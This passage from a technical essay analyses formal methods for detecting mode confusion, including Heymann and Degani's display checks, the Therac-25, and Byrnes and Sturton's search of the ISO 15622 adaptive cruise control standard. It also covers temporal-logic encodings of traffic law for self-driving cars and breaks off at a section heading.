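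In the last row, the car and the driver are the same as in the second, but the analyst has forgotten to include the event "let go". The hands-free and hands-on states now accept the same button and produce no observations, so the full-control check finds no mismatch. Refinement also finds a match, but for a more principled reason. Bredereke and Lankenau define a mode as a potential future behaviour, so two settings that will behave identically from now on are the same mode. Heymann and Degani's check still finds the mismatch because it compares the modes that the analyst listed at the start. An accidental omission is therefore less likely to hide a mismatch from this check, but the check depends on the analyst having listed the right modes.

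### Finding the smallest model that works

Analysts can use each definition to check a mental model that someone has already written down. Heymann and Degani, and Combéfis and colleagues, also used programs to compute the simplest model that passes. A manufacturer could then base the display and the manual on that model instead of trying out one design after another.

A complete description of the machine always passes Heymann and Degani's check if the machine is deterministic and the display shows every event. Their algorithm starts from this description and looks for states that the user never needs to tell apart. It lists every pair of states and crosses out the pairs whose states are in different modes. Then, for each remaining pair, it checks where each event leads from the two states. If the same event leads to a pair that is already crossed out, it crosses out the original pair too.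 It repeats this check until it finds no more pairs to cross out.

For the transmission, the algorithm first crosses out every pair of states in different gears. Within low gear, it then crosses out the pairs that include the third torque level, because the lever leads to high from that level and to medium from the other two. It also crosses out the pair of first and second levels, because one automatic shift takes them to the second and third, a pair already crossed out. The pairs within medium gear and within high gear remain, so the smallest adequate model has five states, one for each of the three torque levels in low gear and one each for medium and high.

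Heymann and Degani also tried a display that splits low gear into two states. After one automatic shift, the display moves to the second state, where pushing the lever should put the transmission in high. The check found an error after two events. When the computer shifted once and the driver then pushed the lever, the transmission went to medium instead of high.

The program then simplifies the display. If an event never moves the user from one state of the reduced model to another, the display needn't show it. If several events always have the same effects, one signal can stand for all of them. Suppose that in hands-free mode the imaginary car follows either painted lines or a stored map, with an icon for each. The driver may let go of the wheel in both cases, and both fall back with the same chime, so the program merges the two cases and the manufacturer can delete the icons.

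When the NASA version of the algorithm compares two states, it considers only events that are possible in both. If the driver could use a stalk to change lanes while the car was following painted lines, but not while it was following the map, the algorithm would still merge the two states, and the driver would expect the stalk to work in both. The requirement that Heymann and Degani added in 2007 prevents this merger.

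For full control, a program sorts histories into those the mental model must contain, those it must not contain, and those that don't matter. In the car with the chime, the model must contain "button, let go", because the car always accepts that sequence. It must not contain "let go" as the first event, because the car is off. It may or may not contain "button, siren", because the car has no siren for the driver to hear. The program looks for the state machine with the fewest states that contains every history of the first kind and none of the second. A learner like Angluin's can do this if it also accepts "doesn't matter" as an answer.

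The model can be smaller because some histories don't matter. Merging the two hands-free states lets the icon change to "map" even when it already shows "map", but the car never does this, so the error is harmless. With the stalk, the two states allow different commands. Full control then requires the model to keep them separate, which makes the icon necessary.

There can be more than one smallest model. Heymann and Degani's algorithm sometimes places one machine state in two groups, and different choices of groups can give equally correct models. Heymann and Degani leave the designer to choose the one that people will find most natural.

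### What researchers have tried it on

The published examples are small. Besides the transmission example, Heymann and Degani reduced an abstract machine with 9 states and 25 transitions to a model with 5 states and 16 transitions. Bredereke and Lankenau used their wheelchair to illustrate the definition, but in 2002 they were still working on a way to check it automatically.

Combéfis and colleagues analysed a more realistic example, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that could deliver X-rays or an electron beam. X-rays required a spreader in the beam, and in the accidents the machine is known for, patients received the X-ray beam without the spreader. The researchers used an existing model with 110 states and 312 transitions, and their first check found nothing wrong. As in the car without "let go", neither the operator's commands nor the operator's observations in the model could reveal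 the mode.

So they added an artificial command to each state, named after the active mode. Full control was then impossible, because after the operator selected X-rays, confirmed and fired, the machine might still be in X-ray mode or might have reset itself unseen. When they made the reset visible, the program produced a mental model with 24 states that gave full control. They then hid an eight-second timer from the operator and made the confirmation key reset the machine after a treatment. The program found that if someone selected electrons, moved back up the screen and selected X-rays, the machine might be in either mode. Researchers already knew of this fault, so the case shows that the method can find a real and dangerous problem, provided the analyst has included the modes in the model.

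Combéfis and colleagues found early on that writing out realistic systems as transition systems was unmanageable, which seems to have been a bigger obstacle to larger examples than computing time. They connected their program to ADEPT, a prototyping tool that NASA engineers use, and analysed an autopilot that already existed in ADEPT.

### Counting states to measure difficulty

Designers can compare designs by the size of the smallest adequate model. Heymann and Degani want the user to have to understand and track as few states and events as possible. The car with the chime needs three states, and a version with the stalk and the icons needs four. The silent car has no adequate model, because no model of it gives full control. A manufacturer can calculate all this before building anything.

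The number is the minimum number of situations the operator must distinguish, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to learn. The Therac-25 model has 24 states. A lift in a 24-storey building has at least as many, but people can use it without training because its states follow an obvious pattern. Heymann and Degani admit that their reduced models are "not necessarily intuitive", and they didn't test whether people learn them faster than larger ones. People may well find six states with sensible names easier to remember than four that an algorithm has put together.

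It also matters whether the driver or the dashboard keeps track of the states. If the dashboard shows which of the five transmission states is active, the driver needs to learn what each one means but not to remember how she got there. The count also depends on what the analyst requires the driver to know. If she only has to know whether the system is on or off, even the silent car needs just two states, but knowing them doesn't help her when the car stops steering. Comparing sizes makes sense for two designs of the same function with the same list of modes.

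### Choosing a definition

Heymann and Degani's check is the natural choice for designing a display, since it treats what the user can see as something the designer may change. Full control has an advantage for writing a manual or comparing how much people must learn to use two designs, because it is strict about which commands work. In both cases, the analyst should include every mode that matters in the model, either as a listed mode or as an event like "let go".

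Refinement works for checking beliefs about what a system *will* do for its operator, such as steering back into the lane or sounding an alarm, and for investigating why someone was surprised. It is the wrong test of whether a silent fallback is acceptable, because a warning in the manual can make the driver's expectations match the system's behavior without giving the driver any way to know when to take the wheel.

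## Finding unpredictable behaviour in a cruise-control standard

All three definitions of a match need an operator's model to compare the system with. But some behaviour is hard to predict whatever the operator believes. If a button sometimes starts the car and sometimes does nothing, with no visible difference between the two situations, it will surprise experts as well as beginners. An analyst can look for such behaviour in the specification alone, before anyone has designed a dashboard or interviewed a driver.

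Leveson and Palmer did this by hand for the MD-88 autopilot. Byrnes and Sturton, computer scientists at the University of North Carolina, automated the search in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness* (2020) and applied it to the international standard for adaptive cruise control. They also tried to work out which of the flaws they found could cause a crash.

### Features that tend to confuse people

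In 1997 Leveson and colleagues drew on Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots to categorize the design features that lead to mode confusion. Byrnes and Sturton list six categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterminism | The same situation can lead to different modes | A stationary car may or may not set off by itself |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The same action has different effects at different times | The 737's altitude button does nothing in approach mode |
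| Indirect mode changes | The mode changes without any action by the operator | The A320 switches from a descent to a climb |
| Operator authority limits | The system ignores or blocks a command | A cruise control refuses to switch on at walking pace |
| Unintended side effects | An action also does something the operator did not want | The MD-88's wheel sets the climb rate and cancels the levelling-off |
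| Lack of appropriate feedback | The display does not show what the automation did | The car's steering stops and only a small symbol changes colour |

A feature on this list makes confusion more likely, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. An adaptive cruise control that never changed mode by itself, for example, could not slow down for a lorry. The list is more useful as a set of places to check that software designers tend to overlook. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, complained that designers concentrate on how the software turns inputs into outputs and on technical problems inside the computer. Bishop, Harrington, Leveson and colleagues (2023) later widened the search beyond the software in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, which adapts a hazard analysis that also covers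 people and organisations.

Aviation researchers were the first to turn some of the six categories into formal properties. In 1998 Butler, Miller and colleagues formalised two of them in an analysis of a flight guidance system, the part of an autopilot that works out the steering commands. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and did not model the pilot's beliefs separately. Byrnes and Sturton objected that Butler's team had identified the conditions for each mode change by hand before proving that the change occurred, so the proofs would not have revealed any condition the team had overlooked. In 2003 Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl produced an exhaustive list of possible flaws in a flight guidance system, but a person had to guide the proofs. Byrnes and Sturton wanted to produce a complete list automatically.

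### The standard and its seven modes

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), also known as ISO 15622, sets minimum requirements for adaptive cruise control. Byrnes and Sturton chose the type that works at all speeds, which can follow another car down to a standstill. They translated the English clauses into a transition system with these modes:

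| Mode | What the system does | What leads out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Main switch → Standby |
| Standby | Waits for the driver | Cruise button → Following, Speed Control or Hold |
| Speed Control | Keeps the speed the driver set | Slower car ahead → Following |
| Following | Keeps a distance from the car ahead | Set speed is now the lower → Speed Control; car stops → Hold |
| Hold | Keeps the car stationary with the brakes | Driver's request, or automatically → Following or Speed Control |
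| Override | Lets the driver accelerate | Driver releases the accelerator → Following, Speed Control or Hold |
| Error | Nothing, because of a fault | Main switch → Off |

In Speed Control, Following and Hold, the brake or the cruise button also leads to Standby, the accelerator leads to Override, and a fault leads to Error. The main switch turns the system off from any mode. (Byrnes and Sturton mention seven modes, but their formal definition lists only six. Hold is missing there, although it appears in their transition table and their results.)

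Where a clause left the outcome open, they included every possible outcome in the model. For example, they found that the standard allows the car to leave Hold automatically without giving the conditions or the next mode, so their model lets it enter either Following or Speed Control. This makes the model permissive, but the extra outcomes are the unpredictable behaviour the analyst is looking for, rather than false alarms to remove.

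### Four properties of a predictable system

Byrnes and Sturton wrote one property for each of the first four categories in Leveson's list. They left out side effects, which concern things other than the mode, and poor feedback, which concerns the design of the display.

In the formulas, m is the current mode and m′ the next one, u is what the driver does (nil if she does nothing), and e is what happens in the surroundings. The internal variables are v, and the ones the driver can see are v̂. The numbers 1 and 2 refer to two cars built to the same standard.

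| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mode changes only | u₁ = nil → m₁′ = m₁ | If the driver does nothing, the mode stays the same |
| Determinism | m₁ = m₂ ∧ u₁ = u₂ ∧ e₁ = e₂ ∧ v₁ = v₂ → m₁′ = m₂′ | Two cars in exactly the same situation enter the same mode |
| Consistent behaviour | m₁ = m₂ ∧ u₁ = u₂ ∧ e₁ = e₂ ∧ v̂₁ = v̂₂ → m₁′ = m₂′ | The same holds even if the cars differ in ways the driver can't see |
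| Operator authority | m₁ = m₂ ∧ u₁ = u₂ ∧ u₁ ≠ nil ∧ u₂ ≠ nil → m₁′ = m₂′ | In a given mode, the same driver action always leads to the same next mode |

Operator authority is a very strict requirement. It rules out a button that starts Following when the car is behind a slow lorry and Speed Control when the road is empty, even though most buyers would want the button to work that way.

Byrnes and Sturton claim that operator authority implies consistent behaviour, which in turn implies determinism. The second implication is correct because two cars that agree on all their variables also agree on the visible ones, so any pair that breaks determinism also breaks consistent behaviour.

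But operator authority does not imply consistent behaviour, because it applies only when the driver does something. For example, a cruise control could satisfy operator authority because every button always has the same effect, yet violate consistent behaviour because it drops from Hold to Standby when a hidden timer runs out. If two cars with this system stood in identical traffic and neither driver touched anything, one car's timer could run out before the other's, and only that car would stop holding its brakes.

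The implication becomes true if the system also satisfies "direct mode changes only", because the two cars then stay in the same mode whenever their drivers do nothing. Without that requirement, passing the operator-authority test means less than Byrnes and Sturton thought when they suggested that a system that passes might need only a good display to be usable. The car with the hidden timer passes the test, but it can still roll away from a driver who has done nothing.

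### Checking two cars at once

A model checker normally evaluates one run of a system at a time. This is enough to check the property "direct mode changes only", because a single run in which the mode changes while the driver does nothing violates it.

An analyst can check determinism only by comparing runs of the system. Suppose that a driver in Standby presses the cruise button and the car enters Following in one run but Speed Control in another. Each run is acceptable on its own, but the system is not deterministic if both can happen in the same situation. Computer scientists call a property of a set of runs a hyperproperty. Determinism, consistent behaviour and operator authority are all hyperproperties.

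An ordinary checker can still handle them if the analyst puts two copies of the cruise control into one larger model. This technique, called self-composition, makes "the two copies are in different modes" a condition on a single state of the larger model. To check determinism, the program starts both copies in the same mode with the same variables, gives them the same events, and looks for a step after which their modes differ. The combined model is much larger, since seven modes in each copy make 49 pairs.

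The second copy replaces the pilot's model in Rushby's comparison. If it can enter Following when the first enters Speed Control, a driver who has memorised the standard could reasonably expect Following and get Speed Control. The method therefore produces pairs of expected and actual modes without anyone having to guess what a driver believes.

To find every violation, Byrnes and Sturton used UCLID, a verification tool that decides whether a logical formula can be false and returns an example if it can. A short program then ran it in a loop:

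1. Ask UCLID whether the model satisfies the property p.
2. If it returns a violation I, record it and weaken the property to "p ∨ I", which means "p holds, or this is the case already found".
3. Ask again with the weaker property, and repeat until no violation is left.

The loop must end because the model is finite. Unlike Rushby's search, it doesn't stop at the first violation.

### From a wrong expectation to a crash

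The loop produces a long list, and many of its entries could be harmless. Byrnes and Sturton sorted them by simulating what a confused driver would do. This again requires a model of the operator, but a simple one, a table that gives the driver's action for each mode she might think the car is in. For example, if she wants to go straight and the car ahead slows down, she does nothing if she thinks the system is in Following, because she expects it to brake for her. If she thinks it is in any other mode, she brakes.

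Some entries are odd. A driver who believes the car is in Speed Control also brakes when the car ahead slows, as if she had an ordinary cruise control. The researchers describe her as ideal, but a driver who knew the standard would expect the system to switch to Following by itself.

The traffic consists of her car, one in front and one behind. She either goes straight on or changes lanes, and the other two cars each speed up or slow down, which makes eight scenarios. Byrnes and Sturton modelled the cars' movement using differential equations with seven variables, including position, speed, heading and the angle of the front wheels. Speeds range from 0 to 40 m/s. A second tool, dReach, searches for starting conditions from which her car would hit another. If it rules out a crash, none can happen in the model, but the crashes it reports are possible only within a small margin of error, so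 a few could be near misses.

A confused driver first does what would be right in the mode she expects. After 1.5 seconds she always realises her mistake and corrects it. Byrnes and Sturton then compare the starting conditions from which she avoids a crash with those from which an unconfused driver does:

safe starts (confused) = safe starts (unconfused) → not dangerous

safe starts (confused) ⊂ safe starts (unconfused) → dangerous

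The comparison is sensible because it doesn't attribute crashes to confusion if they would have happened anyway. But it treats a mismatch that loses one safe start the same as one that loses most of them, whereas other researchers have developed graded measures of danger.

The 1.5-second figure is probably optimistic. Byrnes and Sturton took it from experiments by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf on drivers taking over after conditionally automated driving. A driver who gets a takeover request knows that she needs to act, but after a silent mode change she has to discover that herself. In the MD-88 simulator study, the captain was confused for about 1,000 feet of climb.

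The starting distance is wrong in the opposite direction. All the cars start 4.5 metres apart, which at 40 m/s is a gap of about a tenth of a second. Under the 2018 standard, the smallest gap a driver can select is 0.8 seconds, or 32 metres at that speed. The standard allows a 4.5-metre gap in steady driving only up to about 20 km/h.

This choice comes close to deciding the result. The strongest braking in the model is 4.33 m/s². If the front car brakes that hard while hers keeps its speed, then in the 1.5 seconds before she reacts the gap shrinks by

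½ × 4.33 × 1.5² = 4.9 metres

so she hits the car in front just before she would have corrected her mistake. A realistic gap would prevent some of these crashes but not all. If both cars brake equally hard to a stop and she starts 1.5 seconds late, she needs a gap of 1.5 seconds. The 0.8-second minimum is too short for this. But ISO also requires manufacturers to offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, and this would be just enough. Repeating the search at several distances would have shown which verdicts depend on tailgating.

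### What the search found

The search found 116 violations, and the simulation classed 62 of them as dangerous.

| Property violated | Violations | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | 8 | 8 |
| Direct mode changes only | 24 | 18 |

For a driver going straight on, the most dangerous mistake was expecting the car to be in Following. If it was in Speed Control, Standby, Off or Error instead, a crash was possible in all four straight-on scenarios. For a driver changing lanes, the opposite mistake of expecting Speed Control when the car was in Following was dangerous in all four lane-change scenarios.

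The totals depend heavily on how one counts. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019), a poster on the same standard, reported 23 transitions that violated determinism, half the later number. The number may have doubled because each pair of different outcomes can appear twice, once with each outcome as the expected one, but the researchers do not explain the change. The 116 cases are more useful as a list to work through than as a measure of how confusing the standard is.

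The violations of determinism also mean something different in a standard than in a car. Byrnes and Sturton wrote that such violations make mode changes unpredictable and that no display is likely to make the system usable. This can't be right as it stands, because drivers have used adaptive cruise control since 1998. A manufacturer has to choose one of the outcomes that the standard leaves open, so the finished car may behave the same way every time, and its owner can learn what it does. She is more likely to be surprised when she rents a different make. The poster's definition fits this better, because under it a system ambiguity is one that causes different behaviour in systems built to the same specification.

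Byrnes and Sturton traced the violations to seven ambiguities.

| What is unclear | Violations | Dangerous | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which mode follows Standby | 2 | 2 | Always enter Speed Control first |
| Which mode follows Override | 2 | 2 | Return to the mode before the override |
| When the car leaves Hold, and for which mode | 54 | 25 | Specify every automatic exit; a manual exit leads to Standby |
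| Which of several simultaneous events takes priority | 60 | 25 | Faults first, then the driver, then traffic and internal commands |
| When a timer ends Hold | 4 | 3 | Show it on the display |
| When the system enters Error | 50 | 11 | Show it on the display |
| Whether the car is in Following or Speed Control | 4 | 4 | Show it on the display |

The rows add up to 176 violations and 72 dangerous ones, so some violations must come from more than one ambiguity. For simultaneous events, the researchers' text gives 32 dangerous transitions, but their table gives 25. Because of the overlap, we can't tell from the totals which is correct. The ranking barely changes, and simultaneous events and the exit from Hold account for most of the danger with either figure.

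The ambiguity about priority arises when, for example, the car is in Speed Control and the car ahead slows down just as the driver presses the cancel button. The system could enter Following because of the traffic or Standby because of the driver. The proposed order resolves this in a way that most drivers would probably expect. The previous edition of the standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2010), had already removed part of the ambiguity by requiring the system to deactivate at least when the driver braked harder than it did.

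Clause 6.1 of the 2018 edition makes the proposals for Standby and Override look less convincing. It requires an active system to keep either the set speed or the distance to the car ahead, "whichever speed is lower". This largely determines the next mode, which is Speed Control on an empty road and Following when there is a slow lorry ahead. Byrnes and Sturton thought that the manufacturer was free to choose the mode. Their fix of always starting in Speed Control would satisfy operator authority, but behind the lorry the system would then have to change to Following by itself, which is an indirect mode change and therefore another kind of violation.

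Their proposal for Hold could also make the system less useful. If every manual exit leads to Standby, a driver in a traffic jam who asks the car to move off will get no help. Yet the scope of the 2018 standard describes a system that can start again at the driver's request.

The three ambiguities that Byrnes and Sturton would leave to the display depend on what a driver can already see. In their model, only the car's speed is visible. The 2010 edition required the display to show at least the set speed and whether the system was active, and the driver had to be told about a failure or an automatic deactivation. The foreword to the 2018 edition lists no change to these rules among its main changes. A driver in a car that follows the rules would therefore get some notice when a timer ends Hold or the system enters Error. Treating the set speed as visible would also remove any violation of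 consistent behaviour that arises only because two cars have different set speeds.

The confusion between Following and Speed Control is more likely to remain. A signal that the system has detected a car ahead would help drivers tell the two modes apart, but the 2010 edition recommended such a signal but didn't require it. Drivers can also miss a notice on the dashboard, as many did in Ford's tests. Byrnes and Sturton tested no drivers, so their results can't show how often drivers have these wrong expectations, how many would miss the notices, or how quickly they would recover.

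### How one deleted rule could lead to a crash

The ambiguity about leaving Hold dates from 2018. Until then, cars that could follow traffic to a standstill had their own standard, ISO 22179, which ruled that the change from Hold to Following or Speed Control "shall not be enabled without a driver's request" (ISO, 2009). A driver could rely on the car to stay where it was until she told it to move. ISO then merged the two standards and wrote in the foreword to the new edition that "automatic start from hold is no longer prohibited".

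The change is convenient in a traffic jam, but it also adds a new way for the mode to change. Byrnes and Sturton found that the standard didn't specify the conditions for an automatic start or the mode that should follow. In the two-copy model, both cars begin in Hold and neither driver does anything. One car enters Following and the other enters Speed Control, so the program reports a violation of determinism.

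Now suppose that a driver expects Following but her car is in Speed Control. The queue has begun to move at 5 m/s, and the car in front is 4.5 metres ahead. At this speed the study's starting distance is realistic, since it is a gap of 0.9 seconds. The front car brakes at 4.33 m/s² and stops after

5² / (2 × 4.33) = 2.9 metres

The driver does nothing because she expects her car to brake. It continues at 5 m/s and covers the 4.5 + 2.9 = 7.4 metres to the other car's bumper in about 1.48 seconds, just before her correction at 1.5. If she had known that the car was in Speed Control, she would have braked at once and stopped with 4.5 metres to spare. The unconfused driver is safe from this starting point and the confused one is not, so the mismatch counts as dangerous. (This calculation treats the cars as moving in a straight line, which is much simpler than the study's equations.)

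But the crash happens only if the car stays in Speed Control with a slower car right in front of it. A car that obeys clause 6.1 would switch to Following and brake. Byrnes and Sturton's verdict therefore seems to apply only to a car that breaks the standard or whose sensors have lost track of the car ahead.

The story is more believable if the front car moves out of the lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. The driver's car then has nothing to follow, so it enters Speed Control and accelerates. ISO does not require the system to respond to stationary objects, and the manufacturer may mention this only in the owner's manual. The driver still thinks the car is following traffic and waits for it to brake. This crash can happen without a fault or a breach of the standard, but it isn't one of the eight scenarios, which all have a moving car in front.

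The ambiguity matters most to people who learned on an older car. A driver used to the 2009 rule may look away while the car is in Hold, because her old car never moved without her input. The two-copy search can't find this mismatch because it compares the current standard only with itself. To find it, an analyst would have to write the old rule as an expectation model, as Rushby suggested doing with a pilot's previous aircraft.

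ISO may still settle some of these questions. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018) has been marked "to be revised" since May 2024. The draft of a fourth edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), went to a 12-week vote on 12 May 2026. The summary in the draft's catalogue entry, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, describes starting from a standstill in the same words as before, with the driver asking the car to resume, and does not mention when the car may set off by itself.

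## Checking a self-driving car against rules that state what people expect

A car that does all the driving has no driver who could be confused about its modes. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) points out that from Level 3 upwards the system is responsible for manoeuvring through traffic. Its developers must therefore focus less on how it works with a driver and more on how it behaves towards everyone else on the road. The people with expectations about that behaviour are passengers, pedestrians, other drivers and regulators. Most of them don't know the car's modes, but they have firm views on how it should behave, such as whether it should stop for them at a crossing.

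The expectation model here is a list of rules for how the car should behave. The analyst checks these rules against a trace (a record of positions and speeds over time) or against the planner (the software that chooses the car's path). Traffic law is the obvious place to start, because it is public and every road user is supposed to know it.

### Turning traffic law into formulas

Researchers have used several formal languages, including temporal logic, to express traffic law, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). Esterle and colleagues wrote formulas for German highway rules, such as keeping a safe distance and overtaking only on the left. Maierhofer and colleagues did the same for motorways, using German law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, and later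 for right of way and traffic lights at urban intersections. Encoding a complete traffic code is hard, so researchers often start with a subset, such as the rules for motorways.

Even one sentence is easy to get wrong. The survey gives the example that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. Taken literally, this is

G(red → F(stopped ∧ before the intersection))

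The formula demands a stop even if the light turns green while the car is still rolling towards it. It also accepts a car that runs the red light, drives round the block and stops at the line the second time, because F sets no deadline. With the "weak until" from the altitude-capture example, a better version is

G(red → (¬enter W green))

One rule is that once the light is red, the car does not enter the intersection until the light is green. The rule does not cover the case where a police officer waves traffic through.

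Other rules contain words that can't be copied into a formula, such as a "sufficient" distance. Salem and colleagues cite an ISO technical report that distinguishes rules developers have to interpret for themselves from those like the stop sign, whose meaning carries over directly to many situations. McLachlan and colleagues, whose work Manas and colleagues describe, translate the law first into structured English and then into Boolean logic, and draw the result as charts called Lawmaps. The intermediate steps are useful because a lawyer can check structured English but probably not temporal logic.

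Language models could take over some of this work. In a system by Cai and colleagues, which the survey calls experimental, one module retrieves the traffic laws that apply to the scene. A language model then interprets them and advises the planner, for example to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. The system distinguishes binding laws from advice and gives its reasons in plain language. This suits a car that crosses borders, since someone only has to supply the new country's laws. But the model interprets the law again in each scene, so no lawyer has approved the interpretation in advance. The explanation can also be fluent when the interpretation is wrong.

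It seems safer to translate each rule into a formula once, before the car is on the road, and test the formula on short traces that a lawyer has judged lawful or unlawful. Two traces, one for each mistake, would expose the faulty red-light formula above. Such tests are necessary even if the translator is good, because if it got 95 out of 100 rules right, the developers would still have to find the other five.

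### A following distance with a number attached

Signal temporal logic is a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as speed. It can also put time limits on G and F. The driving-school rule of keeping two seconds behind the car ahead becomes

G(gap ≥ 2 × speed)

with the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second.

Ordinary temporal logic gives a yes or no for whether each drive followed the rule. Signal temporal logic also gives a robustness value, which measures how far the drive was from breaking the rule, or how badly it broke it. A program calculates this value by starting with the innermost parts of the formula and working outwards.

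| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| gap ≥ 2 × speed | gap − 2 × speed |
| not φ | The robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |
| G φ | The smallest value of φ from t onwards |
| F[0,2] φ | The largest value of φ from t to t + 2 seconds |

In the following made-up trace, the car ahead slows down and then speeds up again.

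| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 48 | 40 | +8 |
| 1 | 20 | 43 | 40 | +3 |
| 2 | 20 | 37 | 40 | −3 |
| 3 | 18 | 34 | 36 | −2 |
| 4 | 16 | 34 | 32 | +2 |
| 5 | 16 | 36 | 32 | +4 |

The robustness of the two-second rule is the smallest margin, −3 metres. The negative sign means the car broke the rule. At the worst moment, it was 3 metres too close.

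Few people would object to this drive, since the car ahead caused the problem and the follower dropped back promptly. A more forgiving rule gives the follower two seconds to restore the gap:

G F[0,2] (gap ≥ 2 × speed)

For each moment, the program now takes the largest margin within the next two seconds, which gives 8, 3, 2, 4, 4 and 4. The smallest of these is +2, so the same drive passes. (The last two windows run past the end of the trace, but more data could not lower their maximums.) However, this looser rule would also pass a car that repeatedly tailgates for a second and a half and then drops back for an instant.

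The robustness value also shows how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate before it might change. If the measured gap is off by at most half a metre and the speed by at most a quarter of a metre per second, the margin is off by at most 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1 metre, which is too little to change either verdict. Manas and colleagues see the value as useful for vague laws because it gives a margin instead of only a yes-or-no verdict on whether the gap is "sufficient".

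The number reflects only the worst moment, so a car that is 3 metres too close for one second scores the same as one that is 3 metres too close for an hour. It also isn't the distance to a crash, since in the worst second of this trace the cars were still 37 metres apart.

### Recorded drives, simulated drives and proofs

The simplest use of a formal rule is to check drives that have already taken place. The program calculates the robustness of each recorded trace and lists those with negative values. The results are only as accurate as the recordings. If the camera reads a 30 km/h sign as 50 and the analyst takes the limit from the car's own log, a car travelling at 48 km/h will appear to be within the limit. The limit has to come from another source, such as a checked map.

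Recorded drives also give little information about rare events. Suppose a car covers 3,000 kilometres without breaking a rule. If violations happen at random, the true rate could still be one per 1,000 kilometres, because a car with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a violation (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

In a simulator, the analyst can go looking for violations. This is called falsification, and robustness guides the search. Suppose that a car follows another at 20 m/s with a gap of 48 metres. The car in front brakes at b m/s² for two seconds, and the follower takes those two seconds to respond. The gap shrinks by ½ × b × 2² = 2b metres, so the margin at the end is

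48 − 2b − 40 = 8 − 2b

Gentle braking at 1 m/s² leaves a margin of 6 metres, and braking at 3 m/s² leaves 2 metres. Both runs pass, but the margin shrinks as the braking gets harder, so the program tries harder braking next and finds a violation of 2 metres at 5 m/s². It could not have chosen that direction from the two passes alone. A real simulation has many more settings, such as the weather and the positions of other cars, and no simple formula for the margin. The program runs the simulation, changes the settings in whatever direction lowers the robustness, and runs it again.

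A violation found this way is definite, at least in the simulator, and engineers can replay it. Finding none doesn't prove that none exist, because the program may have followed the decreasing margin towards one group of settings and missed a violation in another. The program can also find violations that no driver could avoid. For example, if another car cuts in 5 metres ahead, the follower immediately breaks the two-second rule. The analyst therefore has to limit what the other cars may do. According to Salem and colleagues, Da Costa and colleagues use formal traffic rules to constrain which test scenarios a program generates.

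Manas and colleagues report that Rizaldi and colleagues formalised several traffic rules in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL and verified some of them, including one on safe distance. Such a proof guarantees that, under stated assumptions, a car whose model follows the rules will avoid certain outcomes in every case.

The assumptions matter a great deal. Take two cars travelling at 20 m/s, and let the one in front brake at 8 m/s². The follower reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision it needs a gap of

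20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 6) − 20² / (2 × 8) = 20 + 33.3 − 25 = 28.3 metres

The two-second rule requires 40 metres, so a planner that obeys it is provably safe here. If worn tyres cut the follower's braking to 4 m/s², the necessary gap grows to 45 metres and the car can crash while obeying the rule. The proof is still correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the worn tyres allow.

A proof about a planner also doesn't cover the cameras that feed it. Han and colleagues built a planner that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and removes any manoeuvre they forbid, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. This depends on the car detecting the zone. A correct planner can also work badly with the rest of the car, as happened with the self-driving car that got stuck in an intersection.

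### When the car cannot obey every rule

Sometimes no path satisfies every rule. In the earlier yellow-light example, the speed limit is 24 m/s, the light turns red after 4 seconds, the intersection is 10 metres long, and whoever is driving takes 1.5 seconds to react. Suppose a car is 90 metres away when the light turns yellow. To clear the intersection before the light turns red, it must cover 100 metres in 4 seconds.

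| What the car does | Speed limit | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates gently after reacting | Exceeds it by up to 3.2 m/s | Clears the intersection in time |
| Keeps its speed | Obeys it | Is still in the intersection for 0.17 seconds |
| Brakes as hard as it can | Obeys it | Enters on red and stops 8 metres beyond the far side |

A rulebook settles such conflicts by ranking the rules. The planner compares possible paths on the most important rule first, and uses a lower rule only if the paths are equal on the higher ones. This car accelerates if the red light ranks above the speed limit, and keeps its speed if the speed limit ranks higher. Manas and colleagues describe work by Xiao and colleagues that groups rules of equal importance, so that any two rules are comparable.

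Neither ranking looks quite right. If the red-light rule ranks first, a sixth of a second in the intersection outweighs any amount of speeding. The analyst could ignore violations below some threshold, but would then have to justify the threshold. The usual alternative is to give each rule a penalty and add the penalties up. This handles small violations better, but has a worse flaw, because enough minor penalties can exceed the penalty for a collision. That can't happen in a rulebook that ranks collisions first.

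Traffic law itself mostly deals with conflicts by listing exceptions. Early researchers used deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, to write them down. For a solid line in the middle of the road, an exception might be

G(cross the line → obstacle in lane ∧ oncoming lane clear)

A ranking that puts avoiding obstacles above staying in the lane has much the same effect, and also covers emergencies that the lawmakers didn't list. But a ranking can allow too much. If the developers rank "make reasonable progress" above the rule against crossing a solid line, the car may cross the line to overtake a tractor. Everyone agrees that avoiding a collision matters more than staying in the middle of the lane, but people disagree about how to order the lower-ranked rules.

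### The Swedish objection to Tesla's speed setting

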